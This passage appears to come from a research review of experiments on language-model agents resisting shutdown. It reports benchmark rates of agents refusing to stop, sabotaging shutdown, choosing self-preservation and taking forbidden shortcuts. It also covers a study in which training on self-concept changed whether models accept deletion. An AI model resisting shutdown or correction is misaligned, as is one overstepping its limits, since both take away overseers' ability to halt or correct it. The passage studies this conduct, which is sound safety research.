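The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three sets of tasks. Doubts about authority clearly mattered, since the rates were 47.5% for Qwen and 23% for Fable 5 in a smaller set of tests on Terminal-Bench 2 without the signature check. But such doubts can't explain every refusal, because 61% of the refusals on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

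These results don't show whether beliefs about persistence played a role. An agent that puts its task first may think shutdown is unlikely, or may think it is likely and want to finish beforehand. Continuing to work isn't a sign of overconfidence either, because the agent was asked to stop itself, so it was right if it expected to keep running until it did. The tests never varied the chance of shutdown or had the models estimate it. *ShutdownMod* also cautions that an agent's stated reasons do not establish its underlying motivation.

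One response does suggest a shortened horizon. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, the model Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". *Survive at All Costs* (2026) examines stronger pressure, using 1,000 test cases in which models face threats such as shutdown. In its case study, an agent managed a company's financial files properly under normal conditions but misbehaved under such pressure. But a threatened agent may misbehave because it has little future left to lose or because it hopes to avoid the threat, so these results can't isolate the effect of a short horizon.

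Another benchmark, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found much more resistance. It tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated person left the agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand over its work. The agents acted to preserve themselves in 26% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the scenarios combined several pressures towards self-preservation, unlike the plain requests in *ShutdownMod*. Agents cited their own fate in 37% of the episodes with self-preservation, the task in 30% and other people in 19%.

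Zhang and colleagues also replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its configuration and data. An agent's self-preservation then blocked the desired outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. Agents cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. So what agents are told about their future affects their behaviour. But restricted mode is less severe than deletion as well as less final, and the researchers didn't measure how likely the agents thought either outcome was.

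Earlier experiments have had mixed results. According to Zhang and colleagues, one study found that telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage among those that already sabotaged shutdown. In another, a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a forbidden shortcut. Thorstad describes a follow-up to the first study in which three models stopped resisting completely when told that a more capable system would replace them.

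*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) comes closer to testing beliefs about persistence directly. Hao and Ho trained versions of five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to and when it ends, but not on statements about preferences or what the model should do. One version learned that it was its weights, the numbers that training produces, and that it would end only when no copy of them existed. Another learned that it was the running process and would end when the process did.

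The version that identified with its weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to delete them. The one that identified with the running process became 52 points more likely to reject a plan to end it. When the plan was to shut down the current system and delete its copy of the weights, the version that identified with its weights approved 74% of the time if an identical system would take over, but 18% if the replacement was unrelated. A model's beliefs about what counts as its own end can therefore change whether it accepts a shutdown.

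But Hao and Ho told the models exactly what would happen, so they tested beliefs about what shutdown is rather than how likely it is. A test of how likely models think shutdown is would vary its stated chance while keeping its consequences fixed, and also ask the models for their own estimates of that chance.
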